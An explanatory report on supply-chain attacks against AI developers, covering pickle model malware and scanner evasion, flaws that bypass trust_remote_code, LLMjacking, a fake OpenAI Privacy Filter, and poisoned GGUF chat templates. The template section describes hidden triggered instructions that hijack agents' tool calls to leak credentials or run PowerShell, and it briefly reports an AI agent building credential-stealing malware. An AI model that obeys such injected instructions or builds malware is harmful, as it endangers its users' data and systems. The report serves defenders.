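# Supply-chain and platform attacks on AI development: malicious models, vulnerable AI platforms and impersonated AI services

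## What AI developers depend on and where attackers can enter

A software supply-chain attack reaches its victims through something they have chosen to use, such as a code library, an update or an outside service. The attacker plants harmful code upstream or takes over a trusted name, and the victims then install the code or send their data themselves. AI developers depend on the same supply chain as other software developers, but they also download models that strangers trained, run new kinds of server software, and connect language models to tools and services that other companies operate. Attackers have exploited these dependencies both through deception and through ordinary programming errors.

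A small team at an online shop might want an agent to answer customers' emails. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as looking up an order or running a command, and software carries them out. To build it, the team could download a small model to sort incoming mail, install some Python packages, lay out the agent's steps in a workflow builder, connect a tool for sending email, and reach a large commercial model through a router. A competent developer could do all this in an afternoon, and would make many decisions about what to trust.

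### The customer-support agent, step by step

The small model comes from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where anyone can publish and download models and datasets. The team is trusting an account name and perhaps a high download count. A model is mostly a long list of numbers, but the risk of opening one depends on its file format. Pickle, Python's format for saving objects, can run code when someone loads the file. Loading a stranger's pickle therefore amounts to running the stranger's program, with access to every file and key that the developer can open. Safetensors stores only numbers and simple metadata, and loading it runs no code from the file. The team may also come across GGUF, a single-file format commonly used to run language models on personal computers. A GGUF file usually includes a chat template, a small script that turns a conversation into the exact text the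 model reads, and whoever wrote the script can use it to add words that no customer typed.

Python packages are a more familiar risk. The team asks for perhaps a dozen, and the installer fetches those plus everything they depend on, mostly from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public catalogue to which anyone can upload. Most of the code comes from people the team has never heard of. It runs on a laptop that holds many credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to services), and it sometimes runs before any program uses it. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI tools, noted that installing a compromised March 2026 release of LiteLLM, a popular router package, was enough to start an infostealer, which is malware that collects credentials and other private data and sends them to an attacker. Its targets included SSH keys (used to log in to other machines),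 Git passwords and the settings folders for Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. The team's build pipeline (also called CI/CD), the automated system that tests, packages and publishes its software, installs the same packages and often holds the keys for releasing new versions, so an infection there can spread to the team's users.

An early attack of this kind on AI developers came in December 2022, when somebody uploaded a package called torchtriton to PyPI. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, already distributed a package of that name from its own index, as a dependency of its daily test builds, but the installer gave precedence to PyPI and fetched the uploaded version instead. For five days, Linux users who installed the test builds received a program that could upload their environment variables, SSH keys and up to a thousand files from their home folder. The program ran only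 if their code imported a particular component, and the stable releases were unaffected. PyTorch renamed the dependency and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat. The package's creator later denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data, according to Wiz's *pytorch nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022), an entry in the cloud-security company's incident database.

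The next dependency is the workflow builder, a web application in which the team connects boxes for "read the message", "look up the order" and "ask the model". The team has good reason to trust it because it is genuine software from a known project. But it runs as a server, often lets users add their own code by design, and stores the keys for the model, the order database and the mailbox in one place. If its login check has a flaw, or if the code-running feature works without logging in, an outsider can run code on the server, which is called remote code execution. The outsider can then use everything the builder can use. With such a flaw, an attacker only needs to reach the server over the internet, and no one on the team has to download or click anything.

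The agent needs a tool to send replies, so the team adds an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. Despite its name, an MCP server does not host a model. To reply to a customer, the model produces a tool call, a structured instruction for the agent software to perform an action. The agent software passes the call to the MCP server, which sends the email. The server author's code therefore handles every outgoing message, usually with a token for the company's mail account. If the server runs on the team's own machine, it can typically read the files there too.

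Agents also weaken an assumption behind older defences, that a team can list and check everything a program depends on before deploying it. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, contrast an ordinary program, whose libraries resolve to particular files before deployment, with an agent that picks documents and tools while it is running. The team cannot list web pages and tools that the agent has yet to find. Yang and colleagues add that developers often give agents broad permissions and long-lived credentials so that tasks do not stall, and that agents may install packages as a routine part of a job. The shop's support agent is relatively low-risk because it has one mail tool and a fixed workflow, but the risk would increase if the team later let it search for its own tools.

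The last link is the API router, a service that forwards requests between an application and model providers and can read and change them. Teams use routers to switch between models without rewriting their software. If another company runs the router, it can read every customer's message and every answer, even if none of its code runs on the team's machines. The answers include tool calls, so a dishonest operator could change what an agent does as well as what it says. If the team runs the router itself, attackers may instead target the provider keys stored in it. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports a Wiz scan of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM installations reachable from the internet. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login, though this figure doesn't show how many were broken into.

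### Malicious components, flawed software and impersonators

Attacks on these links come in three kinds, and the difference matters because a precaution that stops one can be useless against another.

A malicious or altered component contains hostile code when it arrives. The attacker may have written all of it, or may have stolen a maintainer's credentials or broken into a build pipeline to add a few lines to a real project. Altering a real project is worse because its name and history are genuine. Provenance, a signed record of which source and build process produced a file, can expose a package that an attacker built elsewhere and uploaded with a stolen password. It helps much less if the attacker was inside the real build process, because the record will be accurate even though the resulting file contains hostile code.

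A flaw in legitimate software is different from malware because the download contains nothing malicious. The workflow builder would therefore correctly pass both a provenance check and a malware scan. Operators can protect against such flaws as they would on any server, by installing fixes quickly, keeping the server off the public internet and giving it few keys.

An attacker can impersonate a publisher or service by registering a similar name, so that the shop's developers think they are dealing with a well-known laboratory or email company. Verifying that a downloaded file arrived intact does not help, since it is exactly the file the impostor published. Impersonating a live service may involve no malware, because a fake router or model service need only relay the traffic properly and keep a copy.

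Real incidents can combine these three routes. The torchtriton attacker, for example, used another package's name to deliver a malicious component. Other breaches begin with an ordinary mistake that fits none of the three. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traced LiteLLM's second compromise, in October 2026, to a master key that its developers had committed to a public repository in May.

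### Why attackers want these machines

In its summary of the attacks it observed up to June 2026, CrowdStrike (2026), a large American security company, listed what draws attackers to AI systems: secrets, access to models, and computing power. Even at a small online shop, the support agent's machines, including the developer's laptop, have all of these, along with customers' names, addresses and complaints.

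Access to models is the newest item on that list, and attackers can quickly make money from it. Commercial models charge by use, so a thief with a stolen key can run them or resell access at the victim's expense. Security companies call this LLMjacking. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a case from May 2026. The attacker had a long-lived key to a company's cloud account and first tested its permissions with trial requests that changed nothing. The first attempts to use the cloud provider's AI models failed, in part because the account had never submitted a form describing its intended use. The attacker then used the stolen identity to create temporary administrator credentials, probably logged in to the web console, and submitted the form. Nearly 200,000 requests followed in two minutes before the provider's rate limits took effect. The requests varied so much in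 length and choice of model that CrowdStrike thinks most came from the attacker's own customers. CrowdStrike does not explain how the attacker obtained the key.

When CrowdStrike left cloud credentials in a public code repository as bait, one thief who took them tried to call an Anthropic model in seven cloud regions. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reported that within about four and a half hours of the upload in the October LiteLLM compromise, the attacker was checking which AI models the stolen Amazon keys could open. Read and McCarthy (2026), in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, a Wiz post, counted at least nine AI developer platforms that disclosed security incidents in October, and three more in early November. They say the attacks led to LLMjacking at scale.

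Some attackers only want computing power. AI work needs powerful machines, often rented by the hour, which an intruder can use to mine cryptocurrency. CrowdStrike caught an attacker doing this through a flaw in a customer's AI server software. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) describes another case from the same research, in which an intruder mined about $41,000 in Monero on an American technology company's hijacked cloud machines. The sum is modest by the standards of cybercrime, and the victim was not necessarily an AI developer. But the victim pays for the computing time, which would be a noticeable expense for a four-person team.

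### What the security companies have counted

The best-known general account of attacks on AI systems is CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), which covers 2025. Its section "Threats to AI systems" takes up roughly one of about fifty pages and describes two attacks. In one, several groups exploited a flaw in the workflow builder Langflow to steal credentials and deploy malware, including ransomware. In the other, someone published an MCP server called postmark-mcp that copied a genuine email tool and forwarded users' messages to the attacker. A box below that section adds cases of criminals passing off malware as AI products such as DeepSeek, though CrowdStrike says these do not directly target AI.

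In the blog post that launched the report, CrowdStrike (2026) made a broader claim, that adversaries had "published malicious AI servers impersonating trusted services to intercept sensitive data". The only case the report names in support is postmark-mcp, a single server that offered an email tool and hosted no model. The attack was real, and fake model services, such as counterfeit copies of ChatGPT that collect people's conversations, are possible, but this case is not evidence that they were common in 2025.

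In a 2026 press release, under the line "Prompts are the New Malware", CrowdStrike said that adversaries had injected malicious prompts into AI tools at more than 90 organisations. This figure almost certainly refers to a single attack described in the full report. In August 2025, an attacker uploaded malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, to npm, the main public index of JavaScript packages. The code used AI command-line tools already on the victims' machines to generate commands for stealing credentials and cryptocurrency. CrowdStrike responded to more than 90 customers whose systems were running it. If this is the source of the figure, the attacker got in through a malicious package and only then used prompts. The report's widely repeated 89% rise is in attacks by adversaries who use AI, not in attacks on AI systems.

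CrowdStrike's August follow-up has more direct evidence, including the LLMjacking case and an attack that added a malicious dependency to at least 131 packages of Mastra, a framework for building AI applications. CrowdStrike also reports that 16% of the techniques it observed from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack methods involving AI, were for gaining access to AI models. Readers can't convert that percentage into a number of incidents without the total.

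Most of the figures on this subject come from security companies like CrowdStrike, which sell protection, choose which cases to publicise, and see mainly their own customers and whatever they can scan from outside. The press release about the 90 organisations ends with an invitation to start a free trial. The companies' technical findings can still be checked, because other people can examine a malicious package and a program's maintainers can confirm a flaw. Totals and growth rates are much harder to check. Accounts from victims, such as PyTorch and LiteLLM, are useful partly because they include embarrassing details that a company has little reason to invent.

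There is little academic research on the platforms and tools used to build, deploy and run AI models. *Lifting the Veil on Composition, Risks, and Mitigations* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the literature on the supply chain of large language models up to December 2024. It found 218 works on risks in data, models, prompts and code, but only 11 on the platforms that host and serve models and 8 on the tools for building and deploying them. A vendor's blog post may therefore be the only source on workflow builders and much of the other software around a model.

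Download counts don't show how many organisations were breached. Wiz put the downloads of October's malicious LiteLLM release at about 49,000, yet according to Martin, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach five days after the attack. Both can be true because build pipelines download the same package repeatedly, some copies never run on systems that hold a useful key, and companies that lose credentials seldom announce it quickly.

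## Model files that run code or carry hidden instructions

A model on a hub is a folder of files. The biggest files contain the weights, which are the numbers produced by training. The others usually include a configuration file describing the model's architecture, tables for splitting text into pieces the model can read, often a chat template, and sometimes Python code. The online shop's team would normally download and load the whole folder with one line of Python. Attackers and researchers have found ways to put code or hidden instructions into several of these files, so the folder can be unsafe even if the weights are in a safe format.

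### How loading a pickle file runs code

A pickle file doesn't contain an object as such. It contains instructions for rebuilding one, and Python carries them out on a small virtual machine in its pickle module. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PICKLEBALL*, explain how this works. The machine keeps a stack, a pile of values that each instruction can add to or take from. Most instructions do dull work, such as adding a number or gathering items into a list. But models also contain more complicated objects, such as tensors (the tables of numbers that hold the weights), and rebuilding those may require a function from a machine-learning library. Pickle handles this in three steps:

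1. An import instruction gives the name of a function. Python finds the function and puts it on the stack.
2. Other instructions add the values the function needs, such as the name of a weights file.
3. A call instruction takes the function and those values off the stack, runs the function, and puts the result back.

When the instructions end, Python returns whatever is on top of the stack as the loaded model.

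The format doesn't restrict which function a file can call. An attacker can name the one that runs operating-system commands and supply a command. Python runs that command while it is still assembling the model. The attacker can put the call ahead of everything else in the file, and the remaining instructions can then build a working model. The shop's team could test the model on a thousand emails and find nothing wrong, even though the command would already have stolen the shop's keys.

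Security researchers have publicised the danger since 2011. Malicious pickle models found on Hugging Face have collected details of the victim's system, stolen credentials and opened connections that let an attacker type commands. The same weakness affects AI servers that send each other pickled objects over a network. Developers may not realise they are using pickle, because PyTorch and other libraries often wrap it in an archive file with a different extension.

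Hugging Face released safetensors as an alternative to pickle in September 2022, but pickle is still in use. In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues examined repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle files in 44.9% of them. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) applied nearly the same threshold to repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle in 9.3% of 10,023. The second figure leaves out older repositories, so pickle's share hasn't necessarily fallen from 45% to 9%. More likely, publishers of new models are moving to other formats while many old pickle files remain in use.

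### Restricted loaders

One remedy is to let a pickle file call only functions known to be harmless. PyTorch has done this by default since version 2.6, using a short allowlist made up mainly of its own functions. But legitimate models sometimes need other functions. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 219 (15.4%) contained at least one model the restricted loader would reject. Many of the blocked functions came from ordinary libraries such as NumPy.

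Some developers respond by switching the protection off. Flair is a text-processing library whose models need functions outside PyTorch's list, so its maintainers disabled the restricted loader in Flair's own loading code. Anyone who loads a model through Flair loses the protection without choosing to.

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to reduce this conflict. It reads the source code of the library that produced a model, works out which classes and functions the library's genuine models need, and writes a separate allowlist for that library. It then enforces the list during loading, which takes about 2.6% longer. In a test on 252 benign and 84 malicious models, PickleBall blocked every malicious one and loaded 79.8% of the benign ones. PyTorch's loader loaded 22% fewer of the benign models. According to Qin and colleagues, 36 of the 51 benign models that PickleBall did not load belonged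 to YOLO, a family of image-recognition models.

PickleBall's rejection rate of about 20% isn't directly comparable to the 15.4% for PyTorch's loader because the samples differ. The 15.4% comes from popular Hugging Face repositories, while PickleBall was tested on models chosen to represent the libraries it had to handle. PickleBall's makers acknowledge that attackers can still try to combine permitted functions in a harmful way.

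### Why scanners miss some attacks and flag honest models

A scanner examines a pickle file without loading it. It typically reads the file's instructions, notes which functions they would import, and compares the names with a list. Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploads, including PickleScan, and shows the results on each model's page.

A scanner's list of forbidden functions can never be complete. Python's libraries contain an enormous number of functions, including some that were not written to run commands but will do so if given the right values. Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) point out in *ShadowPickle* that more than a hundred packages on PyPI contain modules that can execute code. An attacker can also reach a forbidden function through a permitted one, so the forbidden function's name need not appear among the file's imports. Scanner developers add names to their lists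 each time researchers publish a trick, but other functions that attackers could use remain unlisted.

The PickleCloak attacks, which Liu and colleagues described in *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025), used this weakness and two others. One method found functions in popular libraries, such as NumPy, that were missing from the forbidden lists. Another hid the pickle instructions where a machine-learning library would load them but a scanner wouldn't check. A third placed a deliberate error after the harmful call. The call runs on the victim's machine before the error occurs, but a scanner that hits the error may stop without reporting anything. Scanners now catch some of these attacks. When Pradhan and colleagues tested a PickleCloak model on eight scanners, six raised an alarm. But when Qin and colleagues gave three widely used scanners files that exploit the difference in loading paths, none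 could scan them.

ShadowPickle also attacks allowlists, which until then had looked like the stronger defence. An allowlist relies on a function's name to show what it does. In the most troubling of ShadowPickle's three variants, the file replaces the contents of a trusted Python module and then uses the module under its usual name, so a scanner that checks names finds only a permitted one. The other two variants bring in a new module from the attacker, either through PyPI or packaged with the model.

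Pradhan and colleagues report that ShadowPickle evaded ten scanners and four model hubs, though not every file got past every scanner. The overwriting variant had an evasion rate of 63% across scanners. They also call ShadowPickle the first attack to defeat PyTorch's restricted loader, but that seems too strong. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* describes CVE-2025-32434, a security flaw disclosed in April 2025 that let a crafted file run code even with the restricted loader switched on.

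Qin and colleagues argue that scanners make mistakes because they judge a function by its name without checking how the file uses it. Loading a YOLO model, for example, involves Python's general function for fetching part of an object, which an attacker could also use to reach something dangerous. A scanner that always flags this function raises false alarms on harmless models, while one that never flags it misses some attacks.

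Scanners can raise many false alarms. In Qin and colleagues' tests, Fickling, which is built around an allowlist, flagged 99.6% of the benign models it could scan. PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of the 706 benign models. ModelScan had a false-alarm rate of only 4.2% but failed to process about 30% of the files. The 706 models weren't a random sample. Hugging Face had no valid scan result for 685 of them and had labelled the other 21 "unsafe", though Qin and colleagues classed all 21 as benign. Hugging Face had also put a milder "caution" label on 2,998 of the 8,859 pickle files it had results for. Most users will probably learn to ignore a warning that appears on a third of files.

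DITTO, their own scanner, imitates Python's pickle machine without running any sensitive function. It tracks what the file imports, changes and calls, then passes the important steps to an automated analyser, which checks whether they make sense as part of rebuilding a model. On 959 benign and 92 malicious models, it missed no attacks and raised false alarms on 0.7% of the benign files, which is a large improvement. But the malicious set consisted of attacks that Qin and colleagues already knew about, including a new type they had discovered, so the result is little evidence of how well DITTO would detect attacks designed to evade it.

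### What safetensors prevents

Safetensors avoids most of this contest because the file can't name a function for the loader to call. Independent auditors have examined the format, and Kellas and colleagues treat it as secure. Choosing a safetensors file over a pickle file removes the attack described above and takes the shop's team almost no effort.

However, this protection covers only the safetensors file. Publishers who convert a model often leave the old pickle version beside the new one for people with older software, and a program that loads the pickle file is not protected. Repositories that contained both formats accounted for 1.7 billion monthly downloads in the March 2025 study. The configuration file, any Python code and the chat template are also separate from the safetensors file, so they are not protected either.

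### Custom code and the setting meant to block it

Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many developers use to load models, contains code for the common architectures. A publisher with an unusual architecture can supply Python files along with the weights, and the `auto_map` entry in the configuration file specifies which of them the library should use. This is a legitimate feature, but it requires running a stranger's code. Transformers therefore runs this code only if the user changes the `trust_remote_code` option from its default of false to true.

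Once a user sets this option to true, the format of the weights hardly matters, because the publisher's code can run before the library reads them. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case from 24 November 2026 that worked this way. JFrog, a software-security company, found an account offering a supposedly fine-tuned Llama model whose files were a credential stealer. An AI agent had built the malware. It ran on the agent's machine 14 seconds after the upload and published the agent's API key and database password. The same account later uploaded a second model with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning on it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories that day. JFrog found no sign that the malware had reached a real victim.

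Leaving the option off would have protected a developer from that attack, but several flaws that came to light in 2026 could be exploited even with it off.

The first, CVE-2026-4372, was in Transformers. Pluto Security traced it to a combination of three design decisions. When the library read a model's configuration file, it copied nearly every entry into its own settings, including private ones that outsiders weren't supposed to control. One of these private settings chose the software that computes attention, a part of the model's calculations. Since version 4.56.0, that setting could also point to a package on Hugging Face, which the library would download and import without checking `trust_remote_code`. An attacker could therefore publish a model with one extra line in its configuration file and make the victim's machine download and run a Python package from another repository.

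The attack worked only if the victim had also installed the optional `kernels` package. Developers who run models on graphics processors often have it, but many other users don't. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of the affected Transformers versions in the six months before the fix, and trade-press reports repeated that number. The `kernels` package had about 1.7 million downloads over the same period, which gives a better idea of how many installations were exposed. Neither figure shows that anyone loaded a malicious model. *PYSEC-2026-2289* (2026), the flaw's entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected, although Pluto Security says the vulnerable route didn't exist before 4.56.0.

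Hugging Face fixed the flaw in version 5.3.0 on 4 March 2026, ten days after Pluto Security first reported it. The release notes listed a "security vulnerability" among several routine fixes but gave no severity or CVE number. The public advisory came 81 days after the release, when vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads. The new version does not copy two named private settings and requires `trust_remote_code` for packages from outside Hugging Face's official collection. Pluto Security points out that the first measure is another list of forbidden names, and would prefer the library to accept only settings its developers have approved.

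A second Transformers flaw let a model's publisher grant the permission that the user had refused. When loading a type of image-matching model called LightGlue, version 5.2.0 read the value of `trust_remote_code` from the model's own configuration file, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026).

Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. Zaban and Shani (2026) showed in *FaceHugger* that it checked for custom code while downloading a model but loaded the code in a later step. Any mismatch between the two steps would defeat the check, and they found two ways to create one. First, the later step worked out the custom file's name slightly differently, so an attacker could choose a name that the check would overlook. Second, the library fetched the configuration file just before the rest of the repository, so an attacker who changed the repository in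 between could add code that the check had never covered.

The gap was about 0.3 seconds in tests, and the victim had to be downloading the model for the first time, so the attack is hopeless against a chosen person. It is more plausible with a popular model, because the publisher could briefly make the change, reverse it, and repeat until some downloads fell into the gap.

A third CVE covers three more variants that another researcher reported. In one, a user loads a model from one repository and custom code from another, and the library looks for the code only in the first. In the other two, the user loads a copy already on disk, so the library skips the download step and the check along with it. Version 0.38.0, which Hugging Face released at the end of April 2026, moved the check to the point where the library loads code. Zaban and Shani also found a related weakness in Transformers. A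 user might inspect a repository's code, approve it, and then receive a newer version that the publisher added moments later. The library prints a warning but runs the code anyway. Developers can prevent this by requesting a specific revision instead of the latest one.

### Hidden instructions in GGUF files

If the team wants to run its model on an office computer, it will probably download a GGUF file. Large laboratories tend to publish their models at full precision. Volunteers then make smaller versions that store each weight less exactly, a process called quantisation, and share them as GGUF files. The file therefore often comes from someone other than the model's developer. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, counted about 180,000 repositories on Hugging Face with GGUF files in April 2026.

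*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes the layout of a GGUF file. The file starts with a header and a table of metadata, which includes the chat template. A second table lists the location of each tensor, and a little padding and the weights follow it. Programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio read the parts that the tables point to and ignore any extra data at the end of the file.

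The chat template can contain conditions and loops as well as fixed text. In 2024 this led to a code-execution flaw in llama-cpp-python, a Python package for running GGUF models. The package processed templates with an engine that could reach the rest of Python, so a malicious template could run commands. According to JFrog, versions from 0.2.72 onwards don't have the flaw. Today's poisoned templates don't need such a flaw, because they work by writing text for the model to read, as any template does.

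The poisoned template in Fogel and colleagues' design turns a conversation into the same prompt as a clean template would, unless the user's latest message contains a phrase chosen by the attacker. In that case, it adds the attacker's instructions at the start of that prompt, before even the instructions written by whoever runs the application. Models generally give text in that position the most authority. The change takes fewer than ten lines in a script that may run to hundreds, and the user never sees the added text in the chat window.

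The researchers tested this on 18 models from seven families, using four programs to run them. When the trigger phrase appeared, hidden instructions to give subtly wrong answers reduced average accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15%. Instructions to include the attacker's web address in a reply worked more than 80% of the time. The researchers measured no loss of quality when the trigger was absent, so a team testing such a model before using it would be unlikely to notice anything wrong.

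The researchers also tested agents in 3,868 runs across two standard benchmarks. The poisoned templates took control of the agents' tool calls and got past every defence against injected instructions that the benchmarks offered. A defence that checks a customer's email for suspicious commands, for example, would find none, because the template adds the command separately. In trials with real agent software, the researchers made agents leak credentials and insert harmful code into programs they were writing. Hugging Face's automated scans did not flag the poisoned files.

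A malicious template works only if the model follows the added text and, for an agent, if the agent has permission to carry out the resulting action. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models which follow instructions better may be easier to exploit. If the shop's mail-sorting model were poisoned but could only attach labels, it might send complaints to the wrong folder. The same file would be far more dangerous in an agent that can run commands.

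Two of the researchers work for Pillar Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems and had described the technique in 2025. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* describes how an attacker can arrange a repository so that its web page displays a clean template while the downloaded file contains a different one, so anyone who wants to check a template has to extract it from the file itself. Switching to the safetensors format doesn't avoid the problem, because those models carry the same kind of template in a separate file.

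### The Malspark scan of November 2026

In November 2026 Düzgün, who runs a security project called Malspark, found poisoned templates in use on Hugging Face. According to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026), the scan covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November, of which 226,310 contained GGUF files. It found five malicious repositories from two accounts. All five advertised "uncensored" or similarly altered models, which people often get from volunteers because the original maker doesn't offer them.

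An account called Mir2k had published two of them, each with a Windows trojan after the last tensor. Programs that run GGUF models ignore that part of the file, so the model worked normally, but the safetensors loader would reject a file with extra bytes at the end. The chat template contained an instruction to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. If a user ran that line, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it. The trojan could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and webcam images, and mine cryptocurrency while the computer was idle.

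Mir2k uploaded the two models on 22 and 24 November with harmless templates, then replaced the templates on 26 November. A team that inspected the first model's template on 22 November and downloaded the model again after the change would have received a different template. Comparing the hashes of the two downloads, which are short fingerprints of a file's contents, would have revealed the change. But a matching hash or signature shows only that a file has not changed, and even the original Mir2k files contained the trojan.

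The other three repositories came from an account called timdedid and targeted agents. If a user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a fake system instruction telling any agent with PowerShell access to download and run a script. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so nobody has established what it did.

Antivirus engines and pickle scanners gave no warning about the files, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German report, adds that, according to Hugging Face's documentation, its virus scan covers only files under 2 GB, a size many language models exceed. Mir2k had also disguised the trojan by padding one copy with about half a megabyte of filler and compressing the other so that it had no recognisable signature.

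Düzgün's headline refers to more than 2,400 victims, but that figure is based on 2,428 downloads, and Düzgün acknowledges in the article that downloads aren't people. The number of infections is unknown and may be much lower. ThreatRoundup attributes 1,946 of the downloads to the two Mir2k models, and anyone who downloaded those before 26 November got the trojan without the template that would have prompted them to start it. Loading the file did nothing on its own. A victim of Mir2k had to run a strange command, and a victim of timdedid needed an agent with permission to run commands and a model that followed the instructions.

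Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. That day KIberblick found that an exact copy of one timdedid file was still available on Ollama, another model-sharing service, where it had 173 downloads.

The scan was well suited to what it found because Düzgün's tool compares the end of a GGUF file with the end of its last tensor and examines templates without running them. It covered 572,184 templates, but only in public repositories at one moment, so it couldn't include models that Hugging Face had already removed or later changes to templates. It also didn't search for some kinds of malicious model, such as pickle malware. A template that quietly tells a model to favour one company's products would be harder to recognise than one that orders a PowerShell download. Weights trained to misbehave would pass this scan and every other check described here.

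Other counts differ widely. *Canary*, another audit of GGUF models on Hugging Face, reports 24 malicious templates among 185,000 models. Protect AI, which supplied one of Hugging Face's scanners, reported in *4M Models Scanned* that it had found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models by April 2025. These projects searched for different things at different times, and an "issue" in Protect AI's count may be only a function that could be misused.

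### Why most alarms would be false

Because malicious models are rare, even a good scanner can produce far more false alarms than real detections. If five of the 226,310 GGUF repositories were malicious, a scanner that detected all five but wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones would raise about 2,263 false alarms.

| | Repositories | Flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Malicious | 5 | 5 |
| Harmless | 226,305 | about 2,263 |
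| Total | 226,310 | about 2,268 |

Only about one alarm in 450 would be genuine. If an analyst spent ten minutes on each, the review would take 378 hours, or more than nine working weeks, and after hundreds of harmless results the analyst could easily dismiss a real threat. Even at the 0.7% false-alarm rate DITTO achieved on pickle files, there would be nearly 1,600 false alarms. For half the alarms to be genuine, the scanner could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless repository in 45,000.

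The true number of malicious repositories is probably higher than five, since no scan finds everything. If there were fifty, and the error rate were still 1%, about one alarm in 46 would be real. Narrow tests can also have error rates well below 1%. For example, there is little reason for a legitimate GGUF file to contain an executable program after its last tensor, so checking for one should produce few false alarms, though it would catch only attackers who hide code there.

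False alarms are mostly a problem for the hub, which has to check everything. The shop's team might consider twenty models in a year, so with a 1% error rate it would probably see no false alarms. If it did see one, it could choose a different model.

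## Fake model releases, reused names and counterfeit AI apps

The shop's team can't inspect everything it downloads, so it also relies on reputation. It is more likely to choose a model from a laboratory it has heard of, or one that thousands of other people seem to use. An attacker can impersonate a laboratory by opening an account with a plausible name and copying a real model's description, then use automated accounts to make the copy look popular. Other attackers register a name its owner has given up, or buy a search advertisement that puts a fake download page above the real one. These methods usually don't require a flaw in the hub or the developer's software.

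### The fake OpenAI Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. An online shop might use it to strip names and addresses from customers' emails before sending the emails to a commercial model. OpenAI published it on Hugging Face as openai/privacy-filter. The Hacker News (2026) reported that within weeks someone had published a fake as Open-OSS/privacy-filter.

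In "Open-OSS/privacy-filter", the part before the slash is the account and the part after it is the model. Two accounts can use the same model name, so the attacker could copy "privacy-filter" exactly and needed only a believable account name. A hurried developer could have taken "Open-OSS" for one of OpenAI's own accounts, even though it isn't a misspelling of the company's name, because OpenAI had already released models called gpt-oss.

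HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, found the fake on 7 May. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attacker copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and kept the link to OpenAI's documentation. The one important difference was that the instructions told users to download the repository and run a script.

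The script first created a dummy model and printed fake training results as a decoy. It then called a function that was named like a check for damaged files but fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. Because the command was on another site, the attacker could replace it without changing the repository, and scanning the repository couldn't reveal the final malware.

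The attack relied on the user running a program, not on pickle or the setting that allows custom model code, so a safe format for the weights would have made no difference.

On Windows, the command started a chain of downloads that requested administrator rights and set Microsoft's antivirus software to ignore the malware. It launched the malware through a scheduled task with a name like the Microsoft Edge updater's, then deleted the task. The malware wasn't set to restart after a reboot, but an infostealer can steal data in a single run. On Linux and macOS, the hidden command failed without showing an error.

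The infostealer collected saved passwords and cookies from Chrome, Firefox and related browsers, along with Discord account data and cryptocurrency wallets. It also looked for sensitive files, such as the settings of file-transfer programs, and took a screenshot of every monitor. Cookies can keep a user logged in, so a thief who copies them may not need the password or the code from the user's phone. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the script on Windows to treat the computer as fully compromised and to wipe it rather than try to clean it.

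HiddenLayer also found six repositories that an account called anthfu had uploaded on 24 April. They contained a nearly identical script that fetched its command from the same address. Their names referred to well-known model families, including Qwen and DeepSeek, and one supposedly combined a Qwen model with reasoning learned from Claude. Some of the accounts that the attacker used to make the fake Privacy Filter look popular also followed anthfu, which links anthfu to the account that uploaded the fake.

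The campaign may have extended beyond model hubs. In late April, the domain that later supplied the infostealer was distributing different malware, which contacted a server also used in an attack involving a lookalike npm package. HiddenLayer considers the two operations "possibly linked". Criminals often share or rent servers, so the overlap doesn't prove that one group ran both.

### Who downloaded it

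The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, before the site disabled it. HiddenLayer considers the numbers "almost certainly" inflated.

The evidence of fakery is strongest for the likes. Of the 667 accounts that liked the model, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and digits, and another 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and digits. A few real people may choose such names, but it is unlikely that 98.5% of those who liked a model would.

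The evidence for fake downloads is less direct. The 244,000 downloads in 18 hours average nearly four a second, a high rate for a fairly specialised tool from an unknown account. Hugging Face counts requests for certain files rather than the number of people making them, so an attacker can raise the total with a short script. HiddenLayer didn't estimate how many downloads were genuine. There could have been a few hundred or many thousands, since people do try models at the top of a trending list.

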